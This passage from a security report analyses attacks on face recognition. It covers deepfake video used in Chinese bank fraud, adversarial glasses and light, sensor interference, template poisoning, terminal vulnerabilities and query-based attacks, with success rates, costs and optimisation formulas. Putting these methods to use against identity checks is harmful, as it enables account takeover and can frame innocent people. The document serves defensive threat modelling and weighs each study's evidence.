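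Another Chinese case shows how attackers divide the work. A student in Changsha bought a tool that turned photographs into moving faces, then advertised his services online, as the technology site 快科技 reported in *用AI破解銀行人臉識別！內地大學生4個月盜刷5萬 專家教1招防範*. A fraud gang tricked victims into installing remote-control software and sent him their identity details, photographs and text-message codes. He made the videos and reset the victims' payment passwords, and a money-laundering gang emptied the accounts. He needed very little skill, because he bought the software and other people handled the victims and the money. The text-message codes gave no protection because the gang had stolen them.

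The AI Incident Database's *浙江省杭州市で犯罪グループがAIディープフェイク技術を使って個人情報を盗む* lists a group, investigated by Hangzhou police, that broke into accounts and sold the data to fraudsters. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) covers a man in Nanjing who bought 1.95 million people's personal records, and OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) covers a network in Qingdao that registered false accounts. Both OECD entries are AI-generated summaries, so their details are less certain than those of the Hangzhou case.

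One gang used real people's faces instead of fake ones. *刷脸打卡就能日结工资？* (张 and 苗, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, describes a recruitment office in Ningbo that offered easy work paid by the day. Job seekers handed over their identity cards and nodded and blinked at a phone, believing that this was the job. The office used their faces to verify phone numbers and online accounts, which it then sold. One 20-year-old received 200 yuan and later found more than 20 phone cards registered in their name.

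| Case | What the face check received | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from 2018 | Generated video replacing the camera's | $77 million | AVID |
| Nanjing, reported 2025 | Face-swapped images | 23 accounts, 15,996 yuan | OECD |
| Hangzhou police case | Video made from photographs | 200,000 yuan, four arrests | AI Incident Database |
| Hangzhou court case, published 2026 | Generated video replacing the camera's | Nearly 30 accounts | 金 |
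| Changsha, reported 2026 | Video made from photographs | Over 50,000 yuan in under four months | 快科技 |
| Qingdao, reported 2026 | Generated video | Over 50,000 videos | OECD |
| Ningbo, reported 2026 | Real people's faces | 420,000 yuan between March and June | 张 and 苗 |

The Nanjing man took an average of about 695 yuan from each account and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. His total came to roughly 300 yuan for each month of the sentence, so he either expected to steal far more or thought he was unlikely to be prosecuted. The Ningbo office earned more than 26 times as much without fooling any software, and its staff were sentenced to between three years and three years and four months. Better detection of false video would not have stopped them, because each face belonged to a live person and matched the identity card.

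The People's Daily article mentions face images on sale for 0.5 yuan each. If a successful takeover brings in 695 yuan, the average in Nanjing, an attacker would recover the price of the images with one success in about 1,400 attempts. Identity details, software and labour would raise the break-even success rate, but a rate well below 1% could still be profitable. At one success in 1,000, an attacker with the 50,000 videos from Qingdao would open 50 accounts.

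Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told 马 and colleagues that a platform may be unable to run its more elaborate checks on every request. An attacker can send many cheap videos, while the platform has to pay for each additional check, including those on genuine customers. Wei Jiaqi, a specialist at a Chinese security company, says in *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (崔, 2026) that a single photograph is now enough to generate a highly realistic moving face.

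A threat model for remote identity checks should therefore assume a patient attacker who has a modest budget, uses bought tools and can choose from many victims. Even if the attacker takes little from each account, a bank can lose a lot if the fraud is repeated thousands of times.

### Insiders and state services

An employee may want to let a friend into a building, clock in for a colleague, approve a fraudulent account or remove someone from a watchlist. Their access makes up for a lack of money and technical skill. An administrator who can add a face to the list of authorised staff does not need to deceive the recognition model. Even an employee without special rights can look into the terminal and hold the door for someone else.

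Insiders can often repeat the abuse until a colleague notices. They risk losing their jobs and being prosecuted, and a log that links each change to a staff account makes their actions harder to deny. Some insiders work outside the organisation that runs the system. 金 points out that some platforms buy face checks from outside suppliers and don't control the underlying algorithms. A dishonest employee at such a supplier might know the settings used by many customers.

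A state service might want to get an officer across a border under another identity, stop a foreign police force from tracking its staff, or break into an opponent's accounts. It could buy the commercial system its target uses, hire specialists and test an attack privately for months. It would probably make few attempts in the field, because one failure could expose the officer and the method. If caught, the officer might go to prison, while the service would face a diplomatic dispute at worst. This profile is based on what a state could afford. The threat matters much more for a border post or a ministry than for a shop.

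### Making the system match a third person

Some attackers may want the system to match them to an innocent person, for instance to make it look as if a rival was at the scene of a crime. This is technically impersonation, but the attacker gains from the trouble the match causes the other person. Depending on their money and skill, the attacker could use anything from a borrowed photograph to a custom-made mask. They can often try repeatedly, because a failed attempt may look like an ordinary stranger walking past.

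A live watchlist camera is poorly suited to framing someone, because an alert sends an officer who would find the attacker in disguise. An unattended door suits the attacker better, because it leaves a log entry in the victim's name that nobody may question for weeks. Recorded footage that police search after the event is also a better target. An attacker who is caught could be charged with fabricating evidence as well as with any fraud.

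The Ningbo case shows how much harm a false record can do, even when the criminals only want to sell accounts. The 20-year-old job seeker became the registered legal representative of several companies, one of which had issued tax invoices without paying the tax. Wang Weiyao, a judge at the Ningbo court, told 张 and 苗 that police may summon such victims and freeze their assets, leaving them to prove their innocence. The bank or phone company may lose nothing, so a threat model that counts only the operator's losses would miss this harm.

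### What criminals have done and what laboratories have shown

The Shanghai and Hangzhou criminals replaced the camera's video with a generated face. None of the accounts of the crimes above mentions a pattern optimised against a recognition model, so none of these cases is a confirmed criminal use of one. AVID files the Shanghai fraud under "Adversarial Example" but describes a hijacked camera, so a count of real-world adversarial attacks based on database labels could easily include it by mistake.

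The lack of adversarial patterns in account fraud cases is some evidence that criminals don't need them, since investigators can examine suspects' phones and software and could find the patterns there. A generated video of the victim already looks like the victim, so the recognition model is likely to accept it without an added pattern. The evidence is much weaker for watchlist cameras, because a successful evasion gives no one a reason to investigate.

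Optimisation might still help a fraudster get past the liveness check. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests AdvColor, a method in which the attacker shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the target. The light leaves the facial features recognisable but can make the liveness model classify the print as a real face. A search program looks for colours that work by adjusting just three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue, guided only by whether the model classifies each attempt as real or fake.

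Under ordinary light, 7% of the prints fooled the research model. With the best arrangement of coloured light, 96% fooled it and 88% got through the whole system, including the identity match. The light and a tripod cost less than $38. The search for the right light took an average of 24,315 queries when the program allowed for changes in angle, brightness and blur, far more than a real terminal should permit. An attacker could avoid most of that work by reusing a colour that someone else had found. Three reusable colours got between 24% and 87% of photographs through the research system, depending on the colour and the angle.

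Cao and colleagues had much less success against commercial products. They took 500 photographs under randomly chosen colours and tested them on two companies' liveness models, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2%. A colour optimised for each product might have done better. But one product often rejected coloured light before the liveness model examined the image, and the tests didn't include the identity match. Some of the accepted prints might have passed without coloured light, as 7% did on the research model.

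Even those rates could matter at an unattended door. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of fooling the weaker liveness model within 7 attempts and the stronger one within 22. In practice, a print that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, and a terminal can lock after a few attempts. The AdvColor tests all used single photographs, so they don't show how often a print would pass a check that examines a whole recording.

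The researchers also surveyed 40 people who said they worked in the industry, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Respondents saw examples of different attacks and were asked which posed the greater risk. 78% thought visible changes, such as coloured light or a printed patch, were more harmful, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All of them agreed that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening, but only 24% gave weight to the simplicity of its technical principle. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

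Cao and colleagues conclude that visible but easy attacks threaten commercial systems more than imperceptible ones. The reasoning is sound for an unattended door, where nobody would notice a strange light. Their survey is weaker evidence, because respondents saw performance figures for the attacks, including the researchers' own, before ranking them, and the small, anonymous online sample may not represent the people who run these systems. The reports from customers are the closest to field evidence, but they don't show how many of the reported attacks succeeded.

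Schneier (2026), in *Bypassing On-Camera Age-Verification Checks*, reports that a fake moustache can fool some video age checks. These checks estimate age rather than identity, so a moustache may be much less effective against face recognition. Still, the example shows that attackers will sometimes find a cheap method that the developers failed to test.

The crimes described earlier support the survey's emphasis on low cost but cast doubt on one of its arguments against imperceptible attacks. Respondents thought major software systems now protect their data so well that tiny pixel changes are hard to introduce. In Hangzhou, however, the attackers controlled the phone that supplied the video. Anyone with that control could also change individual pixels, without printing a pattern or worrying about how it looks on camera.

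## What attackers can reach: face, light, camera, device, network and stored records

The Hangzhou fraudsters could feed false video to a shopping platform because they controlled the phone used for filming. Someone walking past a police watchlist camera controls little beyond their own appearance, because the police own the camera, the network and the list. A visitor at a door terminal doesn't own the equipment either, but can stand within arm's length of it, often with nobody watching.

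The table follows the signal from the face to the stored record. For each point, it lists who can usually interfere, roughly what resources they need, and whether the effect lasts over a whole recording.

| Access point | Watchlist camera | Door terminal | Remote identity check | Cost | Lasts over a whole recording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Anyone walking past | Any visitor | The applicant | A hat, mask or printed glasses | Only if it works at every angle the camera sees |
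| Light | Hardly anyone, because the camera is too far away | Any visitor | The applicant | Often under $100 | Often not, if the head moves |
| Camera sensor | Someone who can get within centimetres of it | Any visitor, if nobody is watching | The phone's owner | About $400 to $3,400 | Yes for some people, while the source stays in place |
| Device | Staff, technicians, intruders | Staff, technicians, a visitor who finds an open port | The phone's owner | Little for owners and staff, skilled work for others | Yes |
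| Network | Staff, or outsiders if the camera is exposed to the internet | Anyone on the same local network | The phone's owner, at their own end | Skilled work, little equipment | Yes |
| Stored records | List administrators, intruders | Administrators, intruders, and visitors if the system updates its records | Bank staff, and the applicant, who supplies the identity document | Staff access, an intrusion or repeated visits | Yes, and over later recordings |

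### Face and lighting

A worn pattern moves with the face, so it is more likely to last than most effects an attacker can create from outside. The operator can make such a pattern harder to design by choosing a camera that films in near-infrared, just beyond visible red, as many door terminals and phones do. These cameras work in the dark, and their images change less with the lighting in the room. They also record no colour, so researchers thought they might leave an attacker less to manipulate.

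In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested printed glasses against near-infrared face recognition. They optimised a grey pattern for each of three wearers against each of six recognition models, then took ten near-infrared photographs of the person wearing it. On average, 98.33% of evasion attempts and 77.77% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Extra training to resist such patterns reduced impersonation success to 36.66% on one of the models, but evasion still succeeded in 96.66% of photographs.

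In the impersonation tests, all ten photographs fooled the system in 12 of the 18 combinations of wearer and model, and none did in two. A pattern that works in one photograph will therefore probably work in the next, as an attack on video requires. But the ten photographs were all taken in one dark room, so they varied much less than video of someone walking down a corridor would. The glasses also usually failed against a model of a different design.

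The test systems also had no similarity threshold, so they always named the most similar person on their list. An evasion attempt counted as a success if the system named anyone other than the wearer. But if a watchlist camera mistook one wanted man for another, police would still send an officer to stop him. A real door terminal might also reject an impersonator whose best match was the target but scored below the threshold.

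Attackers can also add light, as in the coloured-lamp attack on liveness checks described earlier. Bystanders can't see infrared light. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes an attack that lit the wearer's face with small infrared lights hidden in a hat. The researchers found a workable pattern of light in over 70% of cases, but this success rate doesn't measure how many people got past a camera. The attack became less reliable when the wearer moved their face, according to the review in *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (2020).

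In their survey, Wang and colleagues judge most infrared attacks better suited to evasion than to impersonation, and note that infrared filters in ordinary cameras often block them. A terminal that films in near-infrared can't filter out the light it needs, so this protection applies mainly to colour cameras.

In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed glasses that shine an infrared laser into the camera, which blurs part of the picture. The laser costs $70 to $90. The system they attacked films people from 20 to 60 cm away, which is realistic for a door terminal or a phone but not for a watchlist camera. They also tested two newer face detectors on pictures from an earlier design, in which lights on a pair of glasses had hidden the wearer's face from the original detector. Both newer detectors found the faces easily.

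A laser that is too weak leaves the wearer recognisable, and one that is too strong hides the face altogether, which gets the wearer past a corridor camera but not through a turnstile. Five people each tried 190 settings, and on average only 18 made the system mistake them for someone else. An evader who searches for the right setting in front of the camera will probably be recognised before finding it.

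An impersonator can try laser settings more freely, because the terminal keeps filming until it finds a match. Impersonating a randomly chosen target was still difficult. Fifteen attackers tried all the settings against five targets, and even the easiest target matched in only 0.77% of combinations. Two targets never matched. The researchers could reach a success rate of about 80% within eight seconds by simulating the laser in advance on a model they knew. Impersonating anyone at all was much easier, and each of the 15 attackers matched at least one person in a database of 1,000. A terminal that searches all enrolled staff is therefore more exposed than one that first asks for a card, because a match with any employee will open the door.

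### Interference with the camera sensor

A camera converts light into electrical signals, and a strong electromagnetic field nearby can disturb them before any software receives the picture. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, measured the effect on face recognition. They displayed faces of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed each one for eight seconds (240 frames) with an unmodified phone, once normally and once with interference. The interference added vertical stripes to the picture, which the researchers describe as subtle to a human observer.

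They then tested seven face matchers. The table gives the false non-match rates with the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Matcher | Normal clips | Clips with interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| antelopev2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100.0% |

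The 100% result comes from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta, so it is a poor guide to products built for face recognition. The VeriLook result matters more to an operator. VeriLook failed on every frame of the clip for 11 of the 50 people, so no rule for combining frames would have recognised them. If the same 22% of failures had been spread evenly over everyone's frames, a majority vote would have recognised all 50.

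Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend models trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the embeddings of different people further apart. Both unaffected models use it, but so does GhostFaceNet, which got slightly worse. GhostFaceNet has fewer than a million parameters, compared with 25 million and 65 million for the other two, so model size may matter as much as the training method.

Some of the study's other measures exaggerate the effect. It counts an attack as successful against anyone whose error rate rose at all. For VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet, interference succeeded against 56% to 58% of people by that measure, although the models' overall error rates rose by less than 2.5 percentage points. At a much looser threshold, set for a 5% false match rate, VGG-Face accepted 96% of the disturbed faces as someone else. But at that threshold, even an unaltered face would have about a 92% chance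 of matching at least one of the other 49 people if the comparisons were independent (1 − 0.95⁴⁹).

The main error rates could be too low or too high for a real system, because Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe comparing frames from the same clip with each other, whereas a door terminal compares each frame with a clean enrolment photograph. For example, if the stripes shifted every embedding in the same direction, the frames could still match each other but not the photograph.

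The source of interference was touching the phone or at most 3 cm away. The researchers tested one phone model, using still pictures of faces on a screen. Their equipment cost about $3,400 including the phone, and they estimate that a cheaper version would cost about $400.

Few attackers would gain much from holding a device against the camera. A passer-by can't reach a police camera on top of a van. A visitor could reach a door terminal, but the door would usually stay shut, which helps only someone who wants to lock other people out. A fraudster can do anything to their own phone, but they want the bank to recognise a face, and replacing the video gives them far more control. The attack may best suit someone who can reach a low, unattended surveillance camera and wants it to record nothing useful for a while.

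Manufacturers could detect such interference without adding hardware. Many sensors have a strip of covered pixels that never receive light, so their readings should stay close to zero. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, raise an alarm when those readings exceed a limit θ. If interference adds δ to a covered pixel, the pixel stays within the limit only if its ordinary noise is below θ − δ. Let N(θ − δ) be the chance of that. An attacker who disturbs r rows of the picture then escapes detection with probability

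N(θ − δ)ʳ

This assumes that the noise in different rows is roughly independent. If each disturbed row had a 90% chance of going unnoticed, 50 of them would all go unnoticed only about 0.5% of the time.

In tests at distances of 5 to 20 cm, the best equal error rate was 2.7%, meaning the method missed 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of undisturbed images. If that rate applied to every frame at 25 frames a second, an undisturbed camera would raise about 40 false alarms a minute, so the detector would need its own persistence rule. The method also needs the sensor's raw readings, which a terminal maker has, but a bank's app may receive only the finished video.

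### Devices and networks

An attacker who controls the device or its network connection can attack the system without altering their face. A later section examines how applicants in remote identity checks do this with their own phones. To gain the same control at a door, an attacker has to find a weakness in someone else's equipment.

Researchers at Trend Micro, in *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* (2020), examined four door terminals from different manufacturers and found that some had exposed service ports and some exchanged unencrypted messages with their servers. Depending on the terminal, the researchers could read staff photographs, add a new user, turn an ordinary user into an administrator or switch off the liveness check. In one case they got the server to unlock the door using only an employee's photograph, with nobody in front of the camera.

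These weaknesses are very useful to an impersonator. An attacker who has added their own face to the staff list, as a dishonest administrator could, does not need to fool the recognition model or the liveness check.

Later reports suggest that such problems have persisted. Kaspersky (2024) found 24 vulnerabilities in a ZKTeco terminal that is also sold under other brands. One let an attacker open the door by showing the terminal a specially made QR code. Others let attackers copy face data or add unauthorised people to the database. An attacker could also print a stolen photograph and show it to the camera, though this worked only with the terminal's heat detection turned off. When Kaspersky published its findings, it didn't know whether fixes were available.

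Cisco Talos found a flaw in Hikvision face terminals that could let someone on the same local network run their own software on the device without logging in (*Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co., Ltd. Face Recognition Modules SADP XML parsing*, 2026). Talos rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. Hikvision released a fix in January 2026, 83 days after receiving the report, but a terminal remains exposed until its operator installs the fix.

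None of this shows how often burglars or dishonest employees use such flaws. The tests covered only a handful of products, and researchers choose products they expect to have flaws. An operator can reduce the risk at little cost by putting terminals on a separate network, covering their ports and installing updates.

Surveillance cameras have similar problems. SecurityWeek's *TP-Link Patches Vulnerability Exposing VIGI Cameras to Remote Hacking* describes a flaw that let attackers take over more than 32 models of professional camera. The researcher who discovered it saw more than 2,500 devices exposed to the internet. NVD's *CVE-2026-8598 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a flaw in some ZKTeco cameras that reveals account credentials to anyone who connects to an undocumented port. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

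Hive Pro's *Targeting the Lens* (2026) reports that attacks by Iran-linked groups on internet-connected cameras in Israel, the Gulf states and other nearby countries increased sharply from late February 2026. The advisory covers surveillance cameras in general, so it isn't evidence that anyone has altered a face recognition result.

An attacker who controlled a watchlist camera could hide everyone who walked past by switching it off or feeding it old footage. If the camera were on a police van, the officers beside it would probably notice quickly, but a fixed camera with nobody nearby would give the attacker more time.

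### Stored records

The comparison also depends on the stored image, which an intruder with administrator rights can change as easily as a dishonest insider can. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1749* (2026) lists a flaw in some versions of HikCentral Professional, Hikvision's management software, that could let someone without an account gain administrator permission.

In a remote check, the applicant supplies both the identity document and the video. Unless the bank verifies the document's photograph independently, a fraudster could put their own face on a forged document, and the recognition model would correctly report a match.

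An attacker may also be able to change a stored record by using the camera. Faces age, and people grow beards or start wearing glasses, so some systems add images from accepted recordings to a person's template, the stored images or embeddings they compare new ones with. Apple's Face ID does this on phones. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, shows how an attacker can exploit it. The attacker first presents a face altered just enough for the system to accept it as the victim's. The system stores that image, which moves the template slightly towards the attacker's face. The attacker then returns with smaller and smaller alterations until the system accepts their unaltered face.

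Suppose the system averages n stored embeddings to get a centre c, and accepts a new embedding x if it lies within a distance T of c. After it adds x, the new centre is

c′ = c + (x − c) / (n + 1)

An image at the edge of the accepted region therefore moves the centre by T / (n + 1). Suppose there are ten stored images and the attacker's own face lies 1.5T from the centre, so they need to move the centre by 0.5T. The first image moves it by T/11, the next by T/12, and so on, and the total passes 0.5T at the seventh image.

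Some systems instead compare a new face with the nearest stored image. In those systems, a single image placed at distance T is enough, because the attacker's own face is only 0.5T from it. Real attackers can't place their embeddings so exactly, but the experiments show the same difference between the two rules.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three recognition models. The attacker had one photograph of the victim and full knowledge of the model, and used coloured glasses to alter their own appearance. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the images of the attacker without glasses. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

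| What the system compares a new face with | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The nearest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary learned from the stored images | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Giving recent images more weight helps a system keep up with a changing face, but it also helps the attacker. With averaging, this weighting raised the attack's success rate after three attempts to between 55% and 86%. When the attacker prepared the glasses on a different model from the system's, only about 15% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, so printed glasses at a real terminal would probably do worse. A system that requires several consecutive matching frames before it updates a template should be harder to poison.

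To detect the attack, Lovisotto and colleagues use the fact that poisoned images all pull the template in the same direction. If Δᵢ is the difference between the template's centre and the i-th new embedding, their check calculates

cos θ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

A value close to 1 means that two successive images pull in almost the same direction. The check caught more than 99% of attacks by the second attempt. At that point, the averaging system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced images. The check's equal error rate was between 7% and 14%, depending partly on how the victim's own appearance changed. Sunglasses caused the most trouble because they also shift every embedding in a consistent direction. A false alarm does little harm if the system only discards the new images and still lets the person in.

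The check needs two new images before it can compare their directions. A system that uses the nearest stored image may be compromised by then, since one attempt was enough for 38% to 61% of attackers. The attacks used in the tests also weren't designed to vary their direction. Asking for a PIN before each update would be a simpler defence, though less convenient for the user.

Template poisoning is mainly a threat to door terminals and personal phones, where an attacker such as a colleague can return several times. It doesn't affect a watchlist of custody photographs unless the operator adds images from the cameras. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that an attacker who can feed images directly into the system doesn't need to poison the template. Most fraudsters in remote checks can do this. At a door, the victim may never notice the attack, because the system still recognises them almost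 as reliably as before. The attacker can keep coming in without a disguise until someone removes the added images.

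## What attackers need to know about the system

Template poisoning worked much less often when the attacker had prepared the coloured glasses using a recognition model other than the target, and few real attackers have a copy of the target model. A threat model therefore has to state what an attacker knows at the start and what they can learn from each attempt.

### Four levels of knowledge

A white-box attacker can calculate how any change to an image will move the embedding. A black-box attacker has to work from the system's responses. Some systems return a similarity score, some return only an accept or reject decision, and some return nothing the attacker can see.

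Attackers who can see the system's scores can learn from failed attempts. If a new pattern raises an impersonator's score from 0.31 to 0.33, they know to keep it, even though the system rejects both images. If the system returns only accept or reject, they can't tell the two attempts apart. The coloured-light attack on liveness checks received only accept-or-reject answers and used 24,315 queries. At five seconds per attempt, that many queries would take 34 hours in front of a real door.

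| System | What the attacker usually sees | How they might learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist camera | Nothing, unless an officer stops them | Published details of the software and threshold |
| Door terminal | Accept or reject, within seconds | Buying the same terminal and testing it at home |
| Remote identity check | Accept or reject, sometimes with a reason | Examining the app, or querying the supplier's public service |

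Some of what an evader would want to know about police cameras is already public. The Metropolitan Police publishes its threshold, and the UK tests name the product. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, advises operators to limit what they release about their models and data. For a police force, that advice conflicts with public accountability, because outsiders can't judge an accuracy figure without knowing the product and the threshold.

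Attackers can also get copies of the models themselves. MITRE describes researchers who extracted working models from Android apps. Others found 1,453 AI models, including some for face recognition, in software packages that companies had left exposed online. If a bank's app runs its liveness check on the phone, every customer has a copy of the liveness model, even if the face comparison happens on the bank's server.

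Partial knowledge of a system can help an attacker a great deal, depending on what the attacker knows. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues attacked five systems that each recognised 100 people, digitally adding patterned glasses to the photographs. The ranges below cover the five systems.

| What the attacker knew | Evasion success with glasses |
|---|---|
| Neither training data nor architecture | 3–23% |
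| Training data only | 3–28% |
| Architecture only | 26–90% |
| Both | 98–100% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing a system's architecture helps an attacker far more than knowing its training data. But they built each system from a publicly available trained model, so an attacker who knew the architecture probably started from the same trained network, which is a bigger advantage than knowing the design alone. Real attackers could have this advantage too, since a small vendor may well build its product on a public model.

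### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker without the target model can optimise a pattern on surrogate models and hope that it transfers. In the strict version, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses, they send the target no queries at all while preparing the attack. An evader looks for the pattern p that makes the wearer's average similarity to their own photograph as low as possible:

minimise (1/N) Σ cos(Fᵢ(A(x, p)), Fᵢ(r))

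Here Fᵢ is the i-th of N surrogates, A(x, p) is the wearer's face with the pattern on it, and r is a reference photograph of the wearer. An impersonator replaces r with a photograph of the target and maximises the average instead. *DiffAttack* (2026) formulates impersonation as minimising the distance between the two embeddings across three surrogates.

Each model has its own embedding space, so the attacker can't copy an embedding from one model to another. But developers train these models for the same task, often on the same public photographs, and the models tend to rely on similar features of the face. A pattern that disturbs several of them probably affects something they share, so it is more likely to work against a model the attacker has never seen. Tong and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees this.

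A pattern can also reach a low average similarity while fooling few of the surrogates. Suppose one pattern lowers the similarity on three surrogates to 0.05, 0.70 and 0.75, and another lowers it to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. Both average 0.50, but with a match threshold of 0.6, the first pattern fools one model and the second fools all three. The second would be more likely to fool an unknown system.

An attack's success also depends on which surrogate the attacker uses. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested every pairing of 60 models that judge whether an image is fake. Attacks transferred more often between models that shared an underlying network or training data, and a model that resisted attacks built on one surrogate could still be vulnerable to attacks built on another. Face recognition is a different task, but a vendor that tests its product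 with a single surrogate could miss weaknesses in the same way.

The largest of these tests on faces comes from a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) used one public ArcFace model as the surrogate and attacked four recognition models submitted by three teams. The private test set contained 44,000 evasion and 220,000 impersonation attacks, all on good-quality still images like those in visa applications. The overall success rate ranged from 31% against the top-ranked model to 52.5% against the weakest. The weakest model already had an equal error rate of 39% on unaltered images, so its result is a poor measure of the attacks.

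The results for the top-ranked model separate attacks that used the surrogate from those that needed no model at all.

| Attack | Used the surrogate | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes designed to survive rescaling | Yes | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Changes concentrated in small patches | Yes | 40.6% | 19.8% |
| Grid of black lines | No | 71.1% | Not tested |
| Coarse corruption of pixel values | No | 81.8% | Not tested |

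The winning team blurred every image before recognition, which removes fine patterns but leaves thick black lines. Any human viewer would notice the two crude attacks, and corrupting pixel values requires control of the digital image. Even so, an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed may gain little from a surrogate model.

Evasion was easier than impersonation against the three better models. Against the weakest, the surrogate-based attacks succeeded slightly more often at impersonation (47%) than at evasion (41%), although Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion was easier for every team.

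### What queries add

Querying the real system can work much better than relying on transfer alone. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic faces that the software matches to a chosen person, even though they look like someone else, for instance a person of another sex. They used the system to compare the chosen person's photograph with 100 prepared faces and collected the scores. From the scores, they estimated roughly where that person lies in the embedding space, much as distances to several known points fix a position on a map. They then used a model that turns embeddings into pictures to produce the synthetic face.

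If an embedding has d numbers and the attacker uses k suitable reference faces, the generated face's expected similarity to the target is about √(k/d). With 100 faces and 512 numbers, that is 0.44. To reach a threshold τ, the attacker needs roughly

k ≥ d · τ²

At a threshold of 0.342, this comes to about 60 faces. Doubling the threshold would quadruple the number, but the system would also reject many genuine users.

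With queries, 86% to 94% of the faces from the better of two generators succeeded against Amazon's commercial face comparison service at the default threshold. Without queries, the success rate was 24% to 48% on one set of photographs and almost zero on another. At the stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the success rate with queries was 4.5% to 13.7%, and up to 41% on a third set.

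The figure of 100 queries excludes the preparation, in which the attacker has to compare the reference faces with one another. This takes up to 10,000 further queries, but the attacker can reuse the results for every later target. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance, so a defence that looks for a long series of slightly altered images would probably miss them.

The attack is best suited to someone who can choose the stored photograph. Kim and colleagues made false profile pictures from their own selfies, uploaded them to three dating apps, and then passed the apps' live face checks with their own faces. They had sent their queries to Amazon, and two of the apps are publicly known to use Amazon's technology. An app that hides scores from its users can therefore still be vulnerable if its supplier sells them to anyone with an account. A bank that reads the photograph from a passport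 chip would be much harder to attack this way.

A system that returns only accept or reject would block the score-based version of the attack. Kim and colleagues worry that this could conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. But a bank could probably explain a rejection without giving a precise score for every image an outsider submits.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs more queries, about 10,000 to 20,000. It uses GaP, a grey patch worn on the forehead to evade recognition. A search program designs the patch using only the system's similarity scores. It starts with a blank patch, tries random additions, keeps whichever lowers the score most, and repeats.

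Commercial services' rate limits would delay an attacker who needs 10,000 to 20,000 queries by less than a day, though Kaznacheev and colleagues argue that the limits make that many queries time-consuming. Microsoft's Azure allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid ones, Face++ starts at about 3 a second, and Amazon allows 25 to 100 a second for image analysis. At 20 a minute, 10,000 queries take a little over eight hours and 20,000 take nearly 17. At 10 a second, the same numbers take 17 and 33 minutes.

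The limits didn't affect the study, because it queried only a copy of ArcFace, not a commercial service. An attacker can query their own copy of a public model as often as they like. The result is therefore better evidence about transfer than about querying a protected system.

### Patterns in front of a camera

On photographs with the patch added digitally, GaP defeated ArcFace in 80.7% of comparisons and FaceNet, which was not used to optimise the patch, in 86.4%. In a control without optimisation, a forehead copied from another person's photograph defeated ArcFace in 5.7% of comparisons and FaceNet in 68.2%. Most of GaP's success against FaceNet may therefore come from covering the forehead with something that looks like part of a different face.

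Kaznacheev and colleagues then filmed ten people wearing the printed patch. Each person walked towards the camera for 60 seconds indoors and 60 seconds in daylight, moving their head naturally within 15 degrees. The software compared every frame with a large public photo collection plus ten added pictures of each participant. The table shows the share of frames the software misidentified.

| Photo collection | Lighting | ArcFace (source model) | FaceNet (unseen model) |
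|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Indoor | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| LFW | Daylight | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA | Indoor | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA | Daylight | 71.6% | 99.4% |

The filmed test had no control without the patch, so it doesn't show how often FaceNet would have misidentified a bare face. CelebA is also far larger than LFW, so it contains more strangers who might resemble the wearer, which may explain its higher rates.

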